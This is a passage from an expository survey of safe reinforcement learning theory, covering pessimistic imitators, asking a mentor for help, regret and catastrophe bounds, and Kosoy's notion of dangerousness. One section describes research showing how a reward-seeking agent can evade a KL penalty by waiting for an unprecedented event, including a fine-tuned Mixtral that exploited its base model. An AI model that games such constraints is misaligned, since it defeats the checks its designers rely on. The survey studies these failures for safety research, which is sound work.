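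A simulated travel agent illustrates the method. It recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves for good if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged about 487 queries per run, and no client left. Clients ask for a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator needed help with roughly 4 per cent of requests. The example is tiny, but it shows that this kind of pessimism can work without constant supervision in a simple enough world.

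An imitator is unlikely to outperform its mentor, so designers usually add rewards. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they commonly start with a base policy that imitates human text and penalise the model for departing from it. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the trained model rather than the base policy was choosing the actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach can fail badly if the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator.

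However, such an imitator must allow for many kinds of behavior in situations it has never seen. Any model of the human demonstrator can be altered so that the demonstrator behaves normally until some unprecedented event E and pursues maximal reward from then on. The altered model fits all past data equally well, and if E is simple, its program is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it some weight. Once E has happened, a reward-seeking agent can act as the altered model predicts. Cohen and colleagues prove that the total penalty for this is at most about the number of bits needed to describe E, the agent's utility function and the level of reward it aims for, plus a small constant.

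The same construction underlies Theorem 11, where it has the opposite effect. A pessimistic agent avoids E because it cannot rule out that disaster will follow. A reward-seeking agent with a KL penalty can instead wait for E, because the imitator assigns some probability to a human doing something terrible after it. If the manoeuvre uses 50 bits, a penalty budget of a thousandth of a bit per action is enough after 50,000 actions. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

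They also fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. The tuned model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they acknowledge that current systems were too weak to show the full predicted failure. They propose using the cautious imitator as the base policy. It gives an action no probability unless every model to which it assigns enough weight does, so the rule becomes "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do". They could not test this because the cautious imitator is intractable.

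### Computability and harmless novelty

None of these agents is practical. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is tractable only with a very simple set of world-models, and the Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable at all. Ebtekar and Cohen note that designers could restrict the prior to guard only against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the algorithm would still be very slow. They hope that neural networks, which seem to share the prior's preference for simple explanations, could approximate it. That is possible, but the safety proofs require the agent to give weight to every simple way the future might depart from the past. An approximation that saves time by ignoring improbable hypotheses would probably drop the hypotheses about such departures first.

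The other drawback, which a faster computer would not remove, is that the agents treat all novelty alike, so they avoid some events that have no practical significance. For example, "step number one million arrives" is a simple event that has never happened before, so a sufficiently cautious agent will hand control to a mentor at that step even if nothing unusual is going on. However, the agent only has to ask for help on these occasions, and there are a limited number of them.

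A more serious problem is that many of the things people would want from an advanced agent are also unprecedented. The first cure for a disease is as novel as the first release of a new pathogen, and may be just as simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent will not achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond the mentors' abilities. The agent may still do familiar things better than its mentors, as the coin-flip example suggests, but a mentor has to be the first to do anything simple and new. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or more adventurous mentors might help, if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe. Designers would then have to prove that a policy that does new things is safe, and using a mentor was supposed to make such a proof unnecessary.

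## Bounding the total chance of catastrophe over a run

Pessimistic agents hand over to a mentor whenever something simple is about to happen for the first time, whether or not it could do any harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead bound the probability of catastrophe. They assume that every step carries some risk of irreparable loss and look for an agent whose chance of getting through the whole run without one is almost as good as its mentor's. The agent decides when to ask for help by comparing its current situation with those in which it has asked before, and it has no prior over possible worlds.

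### Multiplying the chances of survival

At step t, the agent observes a situation x_t and either takes an action y_t or queries the mentor. If it queries, it does whatever the mentor would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these payoffs. This follows from the chain rule of probability, so the risks at different steps need not be independent.

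The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m, which may be imperfect. Regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t).

Both products are taken over the situations the agent meets. If the mentor would survive them with probability 0.98 and the agent survives with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.03.

Plaut and colleagues require this regret to be subconstant, meaning that its expected value goes to zero as T grows, even for the worst payoff function and mentor policy. To see why sublinear regret is not enough, consider a run of 10,000 steps. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the average risk per step is small, but the chance of surviving the run is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If the risk per step is 1 in 100,000, the chance of surviving is about 90 per cent.

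Many standard learning algorithms have a total regret that grows like √T. If we count regret in units of risk, the total is 100 over 10,000 steps, an average of 1 per cent per step. Over a million steps, the total is 1,000. The average risk falls to 0.1 per cent per step, but the chance of survival also falls, to about 3 in 10⁴³⁵. For survival to become more likely as runs get longer, the total risk has to shrink, so the average risk per step has to fall faster than 1/T.

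A longer run can be safer than a shorter one, even though risk accumulates within any single run, because the designers choose the run length T in advance and set the agent's caution to match. An agent with a run of 100 million steps is more careful at each step than an agent with 10,000, and it can make more queries in total even if they are a smaller share of its steps.

In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues say that a standard "doubling trick" removes the need to know T. The agent plans for a short run and, each time it reaches the end, starts again with a plan for a run twice as long. This is a common way to obtain sublinear regret, but it cannot make the total risk go to zero, because the risk from the first short phases stays the same however long the run lasts. Designers could keep the total small by making the first phase long, but they would still have to choose that length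 in advance.

The bound's usefulness also depends on the mentor. If the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero, an agent can have almost no regret and still be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

The later paper takes the logarithm of each product before subtracting. Suppose the mentor would survive with a probability of one in a thousand and the agent with a probability of one in a million. The plain difference is just under 0.001, which makes the agent look almost as safe as the mentor. The difference between the natural logarithms is 6.9, which reflects that the agent is a thousand times less likely to survive. Because the logarithm of a zero payoff is negative infinity, the bound on this version assumes that every payoff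 is at least some minimum μ₀ > 0, and the bound weakens in proportion to 1/μ₀.

### Judging safety from similar situations

Most learning algorithms learn from a payoff they receive after each action, but this agent never observes one. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the real world one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. A surgeon who takes a shortcut without harming the patient does not find out whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. Close calls may give some information about the risk, but they are unlikely to reveal the exact probability.

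The agent therefore learns only from what the mentor does. Since payoffs cannot influence the agent's behaviour, the same behaviour satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

An agent that cannot ask about every situation needs some reason to believe that an action the mentor took in one situation is safe in another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: if an action was safe in a similar situation, it is probably safe here. Formally, each situation is a point in a space of n dimensions, and there is a constant L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

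|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x if the agent does what the mentor would do there. The second is the chance if it uses the mentor's answer from x′ instead. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.01 between the situations, using the answer from x′ adds at most 2 percentage points of risk. The assumption also implies that the two situations must be at least 1/L apart if the mentor's answer for x is perfectly safe in x but the answer from x′ would certainly cause a catastrophe in x.

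This assumption can hold even where danger begins abruptly, as it often does, if situations are described in the right way. The later paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 mm, a description that treated size as a single dimension would violate the assumption, but a more discerning description would place the two spots far apart. Plaut and colleagues add that the agent does not need to know the right description or the value of L. It only has to measure the distance to the nearest relevant situation in which it has asked before. They compare this to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a system has learned from, and they acknowledge that perfect detection remains a major open problem.

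The reply is fair, but much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the measure of distance. If a truck compares bridges only by length and width, it will treat a cracked bridge of familiar size as familiar and cross it without asking. The truck no longer needs a hypothesis about how bridges fail, but its measure must reflect whatever makes them fail. The agent can also run without knowing L, but its designers need at least an upper limit on L to calculate how safe it is.

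Some assumption like this is necessary. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the agent copies the mentor and 0 otherwise, so that any departure is fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent making a sublinear number of queries can then avoid catastrophe, even under conditions that make ordinary learning easy. If the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalization follows from Lipschitz continuity, the more familiar assumption that each action's payoff changes only gradually as the situation changes.

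### Why an agent that rarely asks can still be doomed

Local generalization alone is not enough. Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper shows that if an algorithm's number of queries is sublinear in T, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is certain not to. The result holds even if the situations are independent random points between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence beforehand.

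The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. There are two actions, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which one is right. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is also safe at the edges of the section but becomes slightly dangerous towards the middle, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 1 − L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at every edge, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about which action is right in any other.

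For example, with a million steps, 1,000 queries, 2,000 sections and L = 1, the agent can query in at most half of the sections. It spends about 500,000 steps in the others, where it can only guess, and gets about 250,000 of them wrong. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 4,000, and 1 in 8,000 on average, but the risks add up to about 31. The mentor would be certain to survive, while the agent's chance of surviving is less than one in a trillion.

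The number of sections, f, has to be larger than the number of queries, or the agent could ask once in each section. It also has to be smaller than the number of steps, because otherwise the mistakes would be too small to matter much. With as many sections as steps, an agent that was wrong every time would still survive with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), or 61 per cent for L = 1. When queries are sublinear, a number between these two limits always exists, and the proof uses roughly their geometric mean.

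So local generalization keeps the harm from each mistake small, but the agent can still make an enormous number of them. The construction works because the mentor's answers follow no pattern, but a real mentor's answers presumably do, and an agent that can learn the pattern will make fewer mistakes.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Learning theory has two standard measures of how hard such a pattern is to learn, and both apply to a class of policies that choose between two actions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation based on the learner's earlier answers.

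The class of policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than c metres" has VC dimension 1, because no such policy brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always present a distance halfway between the longest at which the mentor is known to brake and the shortest at which the mentor is known not to, then declare the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is.

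Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both go to zero under either of two conditions. In the first, the mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite Littlestone dimension, and an adversary may choose the situations freely. In the second, the class only needs finite VC dimension, but the situations must be σ-smooth. The adversary then chooses a probability distribution over situations instead of an exact situation, and may give no region more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. If σ = 0.1, a region that makes up 1 per cent of the space can receive at most 10 per cent of the probability. In both cases the agent knows the class.

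The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, and gives them equal weight. A small number ε controls its caution. At each step:

1. With probability 1/√(εT), the agent queries the mentor and reduces the weight of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
2. If it has not queried, it picks a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and works out which action that candidate recommends.
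3. It looks through the unfamiliar situations in which it has already asked for help, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took this same action.
4. If that situation is more than ε^(1/n) away, the agent queries. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The agent adjusts the weights using a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm. This limits the number of times the recommended action differs from the mentor's to roughly εT times the dimension of the class and some logarithmic factors. The familiarity test ensures that each such mistake adds a risk of at most L ε^(1/n), so the extra risk over the whole run is at most the number of mistakes times this bound.

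Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). The expected regret is then of order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

where d is the VC or Littlestone dimension (in the Littlestone case, the factor 1/σ drops out). The number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In one dimension, over a million steps and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The total extra risk is about 1 per cent, and the agent makes about 100,000 queries.

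The algorithm needs both halves. Hedge alone would leave 100 mistakes, any of which might be fatal. With only the familiarity test, an agent might be wrong at every step, so it would have to ask for help unless a known situation was much closer than 1/T. Covering even a line at that spacing could take more than T queries.

The proof first bounds the sum of the losses, so the same bound applies to additive regret. It then uses the fact that the difference between two products of probabilities cannot exceed the difference between the corresponding sums if each factor in the first product is at least as large as its counterpart in the second. Plaut and colleagues interpret additive regret as the total amount of irreversible damage, which fits harms that accumulate better than it fits a single all-or-nothing disaster.

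The agent needs no correct hypothesis about the world, but there is still a realizability assumption, because the mentor's policy has to be in the class that the designers wrote down. The policy must also be fixed, so a doctor who would treat identical patients differently on Monday and on Friday does not fit the model. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the list of candidates can contain up to (41/ε)^d policies for a class with VC dimension d. With d = 5 and ε = 1/10,000, as in a one-dimensional run of a million steps, the limit is about 10²⁸ policies.

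Plaut and colleagues' second algorithm is for one-dimensional problems, and its bound has no hidden constants. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and repeats that answer for other situations in the same interval. After using an interval many times, the agent splits it in half and asks again. Mistakes can happen only in intervals that contain a point where the mentor's action changes. If the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K segments, the regret is at most 2LKT/g², where g is the number of initial intervals per unit of length. The number of queries is at most (D + 4)g, where D is the distance between the two most extreme situations.

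The braking policies have two segments. With L = 1, distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g = T^(3/4), a run of a million steps has a total regret of at most 0.4 per cent and needs at most about 158,000 queries. For 100 million steps, the regret is at most 0.04 per cent and queries make up at most 5 per cent of steps. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses every distance, and despite the infinite Littlestone dimension, because the mistakes the adversary can force near the braking threshold add almost nothing to the regret. The guarantee is therefore meaningful for runs of realistic length in a problem this simple.

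### Three reductions from prediction to reward

So far the agent's only goal has been to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a Markov decision process with traps and infinitely many states. They use three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

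The starting point is ordinary online prediction, where at every step the agent predicts the mentor's action and then learns the right answer. For a class with Littlestone dimension d, a well-known algorithm makes at most d mistakes, however long the run. For a class with VC dimension d and σ-smooth situations, the number of mistakes is of order d log T + 1/σ.

The first reduction removes most of the answers. At each step the agent queries with probability k/T, and it passes only the steps with queries to the prediction algorithm. These steps are a random sample of the run, so the expected number of mistakes over all T steps is at most T/k times the bound for a run of k steps. With d = 5, T = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the prediction algorithm makes at most five mistakes on the sample, and the agent makes at most about 500 in expectation over the whole run.

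The second reduction adds the familiarity test, so the agent follows the prediction algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in others. If it counts a situation as familiar within a distance of 0.0001, and L = 1, the 500 mistakes add at most 0.05 to the total risk. Covering a line of length 1 at this spacing takes on the order of 10,000 further queries, and covering a square takes on the order of 100 million, which exceeds the number of steps in the run. This reduction reproduces the earlier paper's main result but works with any suitable prediction algorithm, not just one version of Hedge.

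The third reduction adds rewards. The agent and the mentor now each have their own run from the same starting state, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards, so it includes all the reward the agent loses by entering a trap.

The third reduction does not change the algorithm. If a bound R on the additive catastrophe regret holds for every payoff function satisfying local generalization, then the regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues consider the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits. The mentor's reward on its own run minus this quantity is what they call state-based regret, which measures how much worse the agent's states are. This quantity minus the agent's actual reward is what they call action-based regret, which measures how much worse the agent's actions are in those states.

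Action-based regret is at most R, because the reward function can serve as one of the payoff functions. For state-based regret, the payoffs are the probabilities of moving into particular states, such as those outside a trap. The transition probabilities must therefore satisfy local generalization, meaning that borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. The proof then bounds how far the agent's probability of being in any given set of states can fall below the mentor's, which implies that state-based regret is at most TR. With R = 0.01, the agent loses at most about 0.01 per step. The guarantee must hold for all payoff functions at once, because avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP does not ensure a high reward there.

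### The price of many dimensions

Put together, the reductions give a regret of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

for classes with finite VC dimension and smooth states, and the same without the 1/σ for classes with finite Littlestone dimension. The number of queries grows with the same power of T. Both are sublinear, so the agent eventually earns nearly as much per step as its mentor and hardly ever needs help. Plaut and colleagues believe this to be the first such guarantee for MDPs with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states. In delegative reinforcement learning the states and hypotheses are finite, although the agent there can outperform a mediocre mentor, which this guarantee does not promise.

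Average regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the time it takes depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) | Steps until average regret is 0.1 | Queries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 10⁴ | 10³ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10⁶ | 10⁵ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 10²² | 10²¹ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 10²⁰² | 10²⁰¹ |

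At n = 10 and a billion steps per second, the run would take more than 300,000 years, and the agent would still be querying on one step in ten. Including the logarithm, with d = 1, raises the number of steps from 10²² to about 10⁷¹. Ten dimensions is not many, since the joint angles and speeds of a seven-joint robot arm make up 14, not counting any observations of its surroundings.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. This is because covering the space takes many queries, not because there are traps. They note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs where every error is recoverable. This supports their broader claim that, for an agent with a mentor and local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is no harder than learning without catastrophic risk. An agent that started with many recorded mentor decisions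 would not have to cover the whole space by asking, and Plaut and colleagues expect that this could improve the bounds significantly.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may be too expensive if there are many agents, or unavailable when an agent needs one. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent can abstain, for a reward of exactly zero, or commit, which means running a policy it has already learned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

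The agent measures how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from the origin, which represents the policy's training conditions. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Unlike the agent with a mentor, this one observes noisy rewards, but only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining. Its goal is sublinear regret in the sum of rewards, compared with making the better of the two choices at every step.

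Liaw and Plaut prove that incautious exploration can make expected regret infinite. Suppose that very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance from the origin infinite, and that committing earns 1 − L × distance. Any algorithm that always commits on the first step then has infinite expected regret from that step alone. Standard algorithms for such problems do this because they begin by trying every action at least once. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first, or committing at first with only a fixed probability, does not help.

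Caution does not always keep regret low. Suppose that every situation lies at a distance of T from the origin, where T is the number of steps in the run, and that the agent cannot tell which of two worlds it is in. Committing always earns 1 in the first world and 1 − LT in the second. With L = 1 and a run of 1,000 steps, an agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the first world, while an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the second. No algorithm can have sublinear regret in both. This is essentially the earlier two-world example with a safe option added, because the agent cannot find out what it is missing by taking that option.

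The agent can learn between these extremes. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball around the origin and always abstains outside it. Inside the ball, it divides the space into small cubes and commits by default to gather evidence about each one. It stops committing in a cube only when the rewards observed there show that committing does harm, even after generous allowances for noise and variation within the cube.

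The radius of the ball determines how cautious the agent is, and Liaw and Plaut set it to ln T. For a million steps, ln T is about 14, so with L = 1 the expected loss from a single mistake is at most about 14. For a trillion steps, the bound is about 28. A longer run therefore allows slightly larger mistakes, but they become negligible relative to its length.

When the situations are independent draws from the same fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

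(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² now measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball, and it again suffers from high dimension. The second is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside. For any fixed distribution, the probability in this term goes to zero as T grows, so the total is sublinear. It can go to zero very slowly, however. If the probability of a distance greater than r is 1/r, about 7 per cent of situations lie outside the ball in a run of a million steps, and nearly 4 per cent still do in a run of a trillion. Designers who know the distribution can choose a larger radius and miss fewer opportunities, but each mistake may then cost more.

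The algorithm must also be given L and the noise level, and it needs an option to do nothing, which must always be safe. A program that recommends treatments can return no answer, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no comparable option because stopping there is dangerous.

This is also a weaker kind of safety than a small total chance of catastrophe. Inside its ball, the agent learns which situations are harmful by committing in them and taking the losses. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run makes any given loss insignificant. That is not true of a trap, and they suggest that future models of learning without a mentor might include traps.

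## What implies what: dangerousness, catastrophe probability and regret

Kosoy gives two answers to whether avoiding catastrophe needs its own guarantee. In her theorem on delegative reinforcement learning, safety follows from a regret bound, while in her forum comment she asks for a dangerousness bound as well as a regret bound. The two answers are compatible because low regret limits S-dangerousness in any world where the agent has low regret, but regret bounds cover only some of the worlds the agent might be in.

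### Low regret limits dangerousness

Suppose that the agent's regret in some world is R. Kosoy does not state what this implies for S-dangerousness, but it follows from her definitions in three steps:

1. No policy beats the optimal one, so following the baseline until S and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most EU(π*).
2. An agent that switches to the optimal policy at S does at least as well as one that carries on as before. So following the agent until S and acting optimally afterwards is worth at least EU(π*) − R.
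3. S-dangerousness is the first of these values minus the second, so D_S ≤ R.

The agent that permanently capped earnings at 0.55, when an optimal policy could have earned 0.9, has a regret of 0.35. Its S-dangerousness was 0.31 when S came a tenth of the way through the run. The S-dangerousness approaches 0.35 as S moves towards the start, but never exceeds it.

Step 2 holds only if the policy that takes over is optimal from whatever position the agent has reached, and if we calculate regret and dangerousness with the same probabilities and utilities. Suppose an agent builds a reactor and runs it at half power, which earns 0.9 per unit of time and is the best possible result. The user wrongly believes that full power is safe. If S happens halfway through and the policy that takes over is optimal only by the user's beliefs, it turns the reactor up and destroys everything, so the total is 0.45.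 A baseline that earns 0.5 per unit of time, and leaves no time to build a reactor after S, has a total of 0.5. By the true probabilities, the agent has zero regret and a dangerousness of 0.05.

The policy that regret is measured against also matters. If the mentor earns 0.5, the agent that capped earnings at 0.55 has a regret of −0.05 relative to the mentor but is still dangerous. To get a valid limit on dangerousness, we have to add the mentor's own regret of 0.4, which again gives 0.35. Similarly, a bound on regret averaged over several worlds bounds only the average dangerousness.

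The inequality holds for every event S, including events that the agent's own behaviour brings about or prevents. But a dangerousness bound that covered such events would be far too strict, a problem that Kosoy does not discuss. For example, S could be the event that the first action matches the baseline's. If the agent's first action is different, S happens at once under the baseline and never under the agent. The baseline then gets an optimal successor for nearly the whole run and the agent gets none, so the agent's dangerousness is roughly its entire regret. A harmless learner would fail the bound just because its first action was different. For the bound to be a criterion separate from regret, the timing of S must not depend on the policy. Noon and the arrival of a new AI system are events of this kind, and the examples that follow use such events.

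### Where a separate bound is still needed

A dangerousness bound adds nothing in a world where designers already have a small enough regret bound. It matters where they have no regret bound, mainly when realizability fails, which is the case that worried Kosoy. The truck whose hypotheses all describe a sound bridge has no regret guarantee in the world where the bridge is weak, so the inequality can't be used to bound its dangerousness there. A dangerousness bound would cover that world too, provided the world met the basic assumptions.

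A regret bound can also be true but too loose to be useful, as Kosoy's is except in extremely long runs. Any dangerousness bound derived from it is just as loose.

Conversely, low S-dangerousness does not imply low regret. An agent that copies the baseline has zero S-dangerousness but the same regret as the baseline. If the baseline earns 0.5 and the optimum is 0.9, the agent's regret stays at 0.4 however long it runs.

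A dangerousness bound still guarantees a little competence. If S never happens, a bound of d means that the agent's expected utility is at least the baseline's minus d, so its regret is at most the baseline's regret plus d. In the copier's world, a bound of 0.01 means a regret of at most 0.41. If the baseline were optimal, the dangerousness bound would also be a regret bound, but designers with an optimal baseline would have little need for a learning agent.

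Researchers who study conservative exploration also treat the two demands separately. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent has to approach optimal performance over time, and at no point may it do significantly worse than a known baseline. Most algorithms of this kind follow the baseline at first to build up a budget, then spend the budget on exploration, according to *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023). That paper also quotes a lower bound on regret, due to Yang and colleagues, for agents that must never violate such a constraint. In learning over K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, regret is at least of order

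√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀ / (κ(κ + Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the optimum and κ is the loss the designers will tolerate relative to the baseline. The second term is the price of the constraint. With Δ₀ = 0.4, reducing κ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it about twelve times larger. But it does not grow with K, so in a long run the constraint costs little compared with ordinary learning.

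This is encouraging, but the agent starts afresh in every episode, and the constraint covers only what the agent earns. The agent that capped all later earnings at 0.55 always earns more than the baseline, so it would pass. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* does describe the danger that departing from the baseline may lead to states where even the baseline no longer performs well.

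A budget also allows bad behaviour later. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per episode and the designers tolerate an average loss of 0.05. After following the baseline for 1,000 episodes, the agent can earn nothing for the next 111 and still satisfy the constraint. The 2023 paper prevents this by applying the constraint to each episode separately.

Kosoy's bound allows something similar, because it adds up gains and losses from the start of the run. An agent could earn at a rate of 0.9 for the first half of a run, against the baseline's 0.5, and then enter a trap that limits any policy to 0.5 from then on. Its total is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If S happens just after half time, the baseline followed by the optimal policy also totals 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, so the dangerousness is zero. For any other time it is negative. The agent's earlier gains offset the loss from the trap. Certificates that limited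 the error of each action separately would catch this.

### Traps, and why late ones count for less

Low regret also limits an agent's chance of entering a trap. Kosoy proves that regret is a discounted sum of the losses from single actions:

Reg = Σ γⁿ E[V(xₙ) − Q(xₙ, aₙ)].

Here V(x) is the best value obtainable from state x, and Q(x, a) is the best value still obtainable after taking action a there. The sum resembles the one for S-dangerousness, but it measures each action against the optimal policy instead of the baseline. No term can therefore be negative, so an agent cannot offset a trap with earlier gains.

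Now suppose that every action leading into a trap costs at least c, meaning that V(x) − Q(x, a) ≥ c. If the agent takes such an action at step n with probability pₙ, step n contributes at least γⁿ · c · pₙ to the regret. Dividing the total by c gives

Σ γⁿ pₙ ≤ R / c.

Kosoy does not state this conclusion, but it follows from her formula alone. The left-hand side is the chance of entering a trap, discounted by when it happens. With R = 0.01 and c = 0.5, this discounted chance is at most 2 per cent. In the two-world example, the fatal action causes a loss of γ. If the agent takes it on the first step with probability p, the regret is γp and the bound is exactly p.

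Because of discounting, a late catastrophe adds little to regret. A trap at step n can destroy only the rewards after step n, which are worth at most γⁿ at the start of the run. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to enter a worthless trap at step 100 has a regret of about 0.36. If it enters the trap at step 500, its regret is about 0.0065, although the catastrophe is just as certain. To bound the undiscounted probability of a trap within the first m steps, we divide R / c by γᵐ. With R = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the bound is about 5 per cent for the first 100 steps and 41 per cent for the first 300. Beyond about 390 steps it exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

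The problem remains without a discount factor. In a run of a million steps with rewards of at most 1, an agent that enters a trap 1,000 steps before the end loses at most 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the possible total. If it always does this √T steps before the end of a run of length T, its regret is sublinear even though it causes a catastrophe every time. Unless nothing matters after the run, the designers have to include the value of what comes afterwards in the agent's utility. The survival probability that Plaut and colleagues use does not have this weakness, since a fatal last step reduces the product to zero.

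Low regret limits the value lost through avoidable risk, but not the risks that the optimal policy would also take. If an operation carries a 5 per cent risk of death and leaving the patient untreated carries a 30 per cent risk, a surgeon who operates has zero regret and still loses one patient in twenty.

### An expected loss is not a probability

The same is true of dangerousness, which compares expected utilities. Let a catastrophe have utility 0 and let every other outcome have a utility of at most 1. If the agent causes a catastrophe with probability p, its expected utility is at most 1 − p. If the baseline is worth b and the agent satisfies a dangerousness bound of d, then, taking an S that never happens, its expected utility is at least b − d. Putting these together,

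p ≤ 1 − b + d.

For b = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.11. This is much weaker than a bound of 0.01 might suggest, but we cannot improve on it without further assumptions. An agent constrained only by the direct comparison can produce utility 1 with probability 0.89 and a catastrophe otherwise, which meets the bound exactly. To guarantee that the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.001, we would need a baseline worth at least 0.999 and a d smaller than 0.001.

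A gamble with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 60 per cent chance of utility 1 has an expected utility of 0.6. Compared directly with a baseline worth 0.5, its dangerousness is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the gamble is the best option anyone will ever have, taking it involves no regret, so it passes for every S because D_S ≤ R. But if a successor could later reach a utility of 0.8 without gambling, as long as nobody has gambled first, then choosing S to be the successor's arrival gives a dangerousness of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The requirement to cover every S therefore excludes premature gambles but permits those that an optimal policy would also accept.

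A bound that allows a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe looks like a failure. The best defence is that the values assigned to outcomes already reflect how bad the user thinks a catastrophe is. A user who values the baseline at 0.5 is indifferent between the baseline and a fair coin toss between catastrophe and the best possible outcome. That user should welcome a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Most people would not accept the coin toss, so 0.5 is the wrong value for them. A user who would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe in exchange for the best outcome values the baseline at 0.999. For that user, the same gamble has a dangerousness of 0.399 and fails any sensible bound.

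The baseline may be dangerous too. Suppose its expected utility is 0.5 because it leads to a catastrophe half the time and to utility 1 otherwise. The gamble then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 40 per cent, so forbidding it would make a catastrophe more likely. Kosoy's definition treats this baseline the same as one that is certain to yield 0.5, because their expected utilities are equal.

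One can instead limit the probability of catastrophe directly. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) designates certain states as failures and looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that reach a failure state with at most a given probability. A limit of 1 per cent excludes the gamble however high its payoff. But if the baseline fails half the time, this limit also excludes an agent that reduces the risk to 5 per cent, unless the designers set the limit relative to the baseline.

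A limit on the probability of catastrophe does not limit dangerousness either. An agent that never causes a catastrophe but runs everything so badly that the result is worth 0.1 has a dangerousness of 0.4 relative to a baseline worth 0.5. A guarantee that an agent will not be the first to cause a simple unprecedented event also does not limit dangerousness, because the agent can still waste resources in familiar ways. Nor does low dangerousness imply that guarantee, since an agent with low dangerousness may do many new things.

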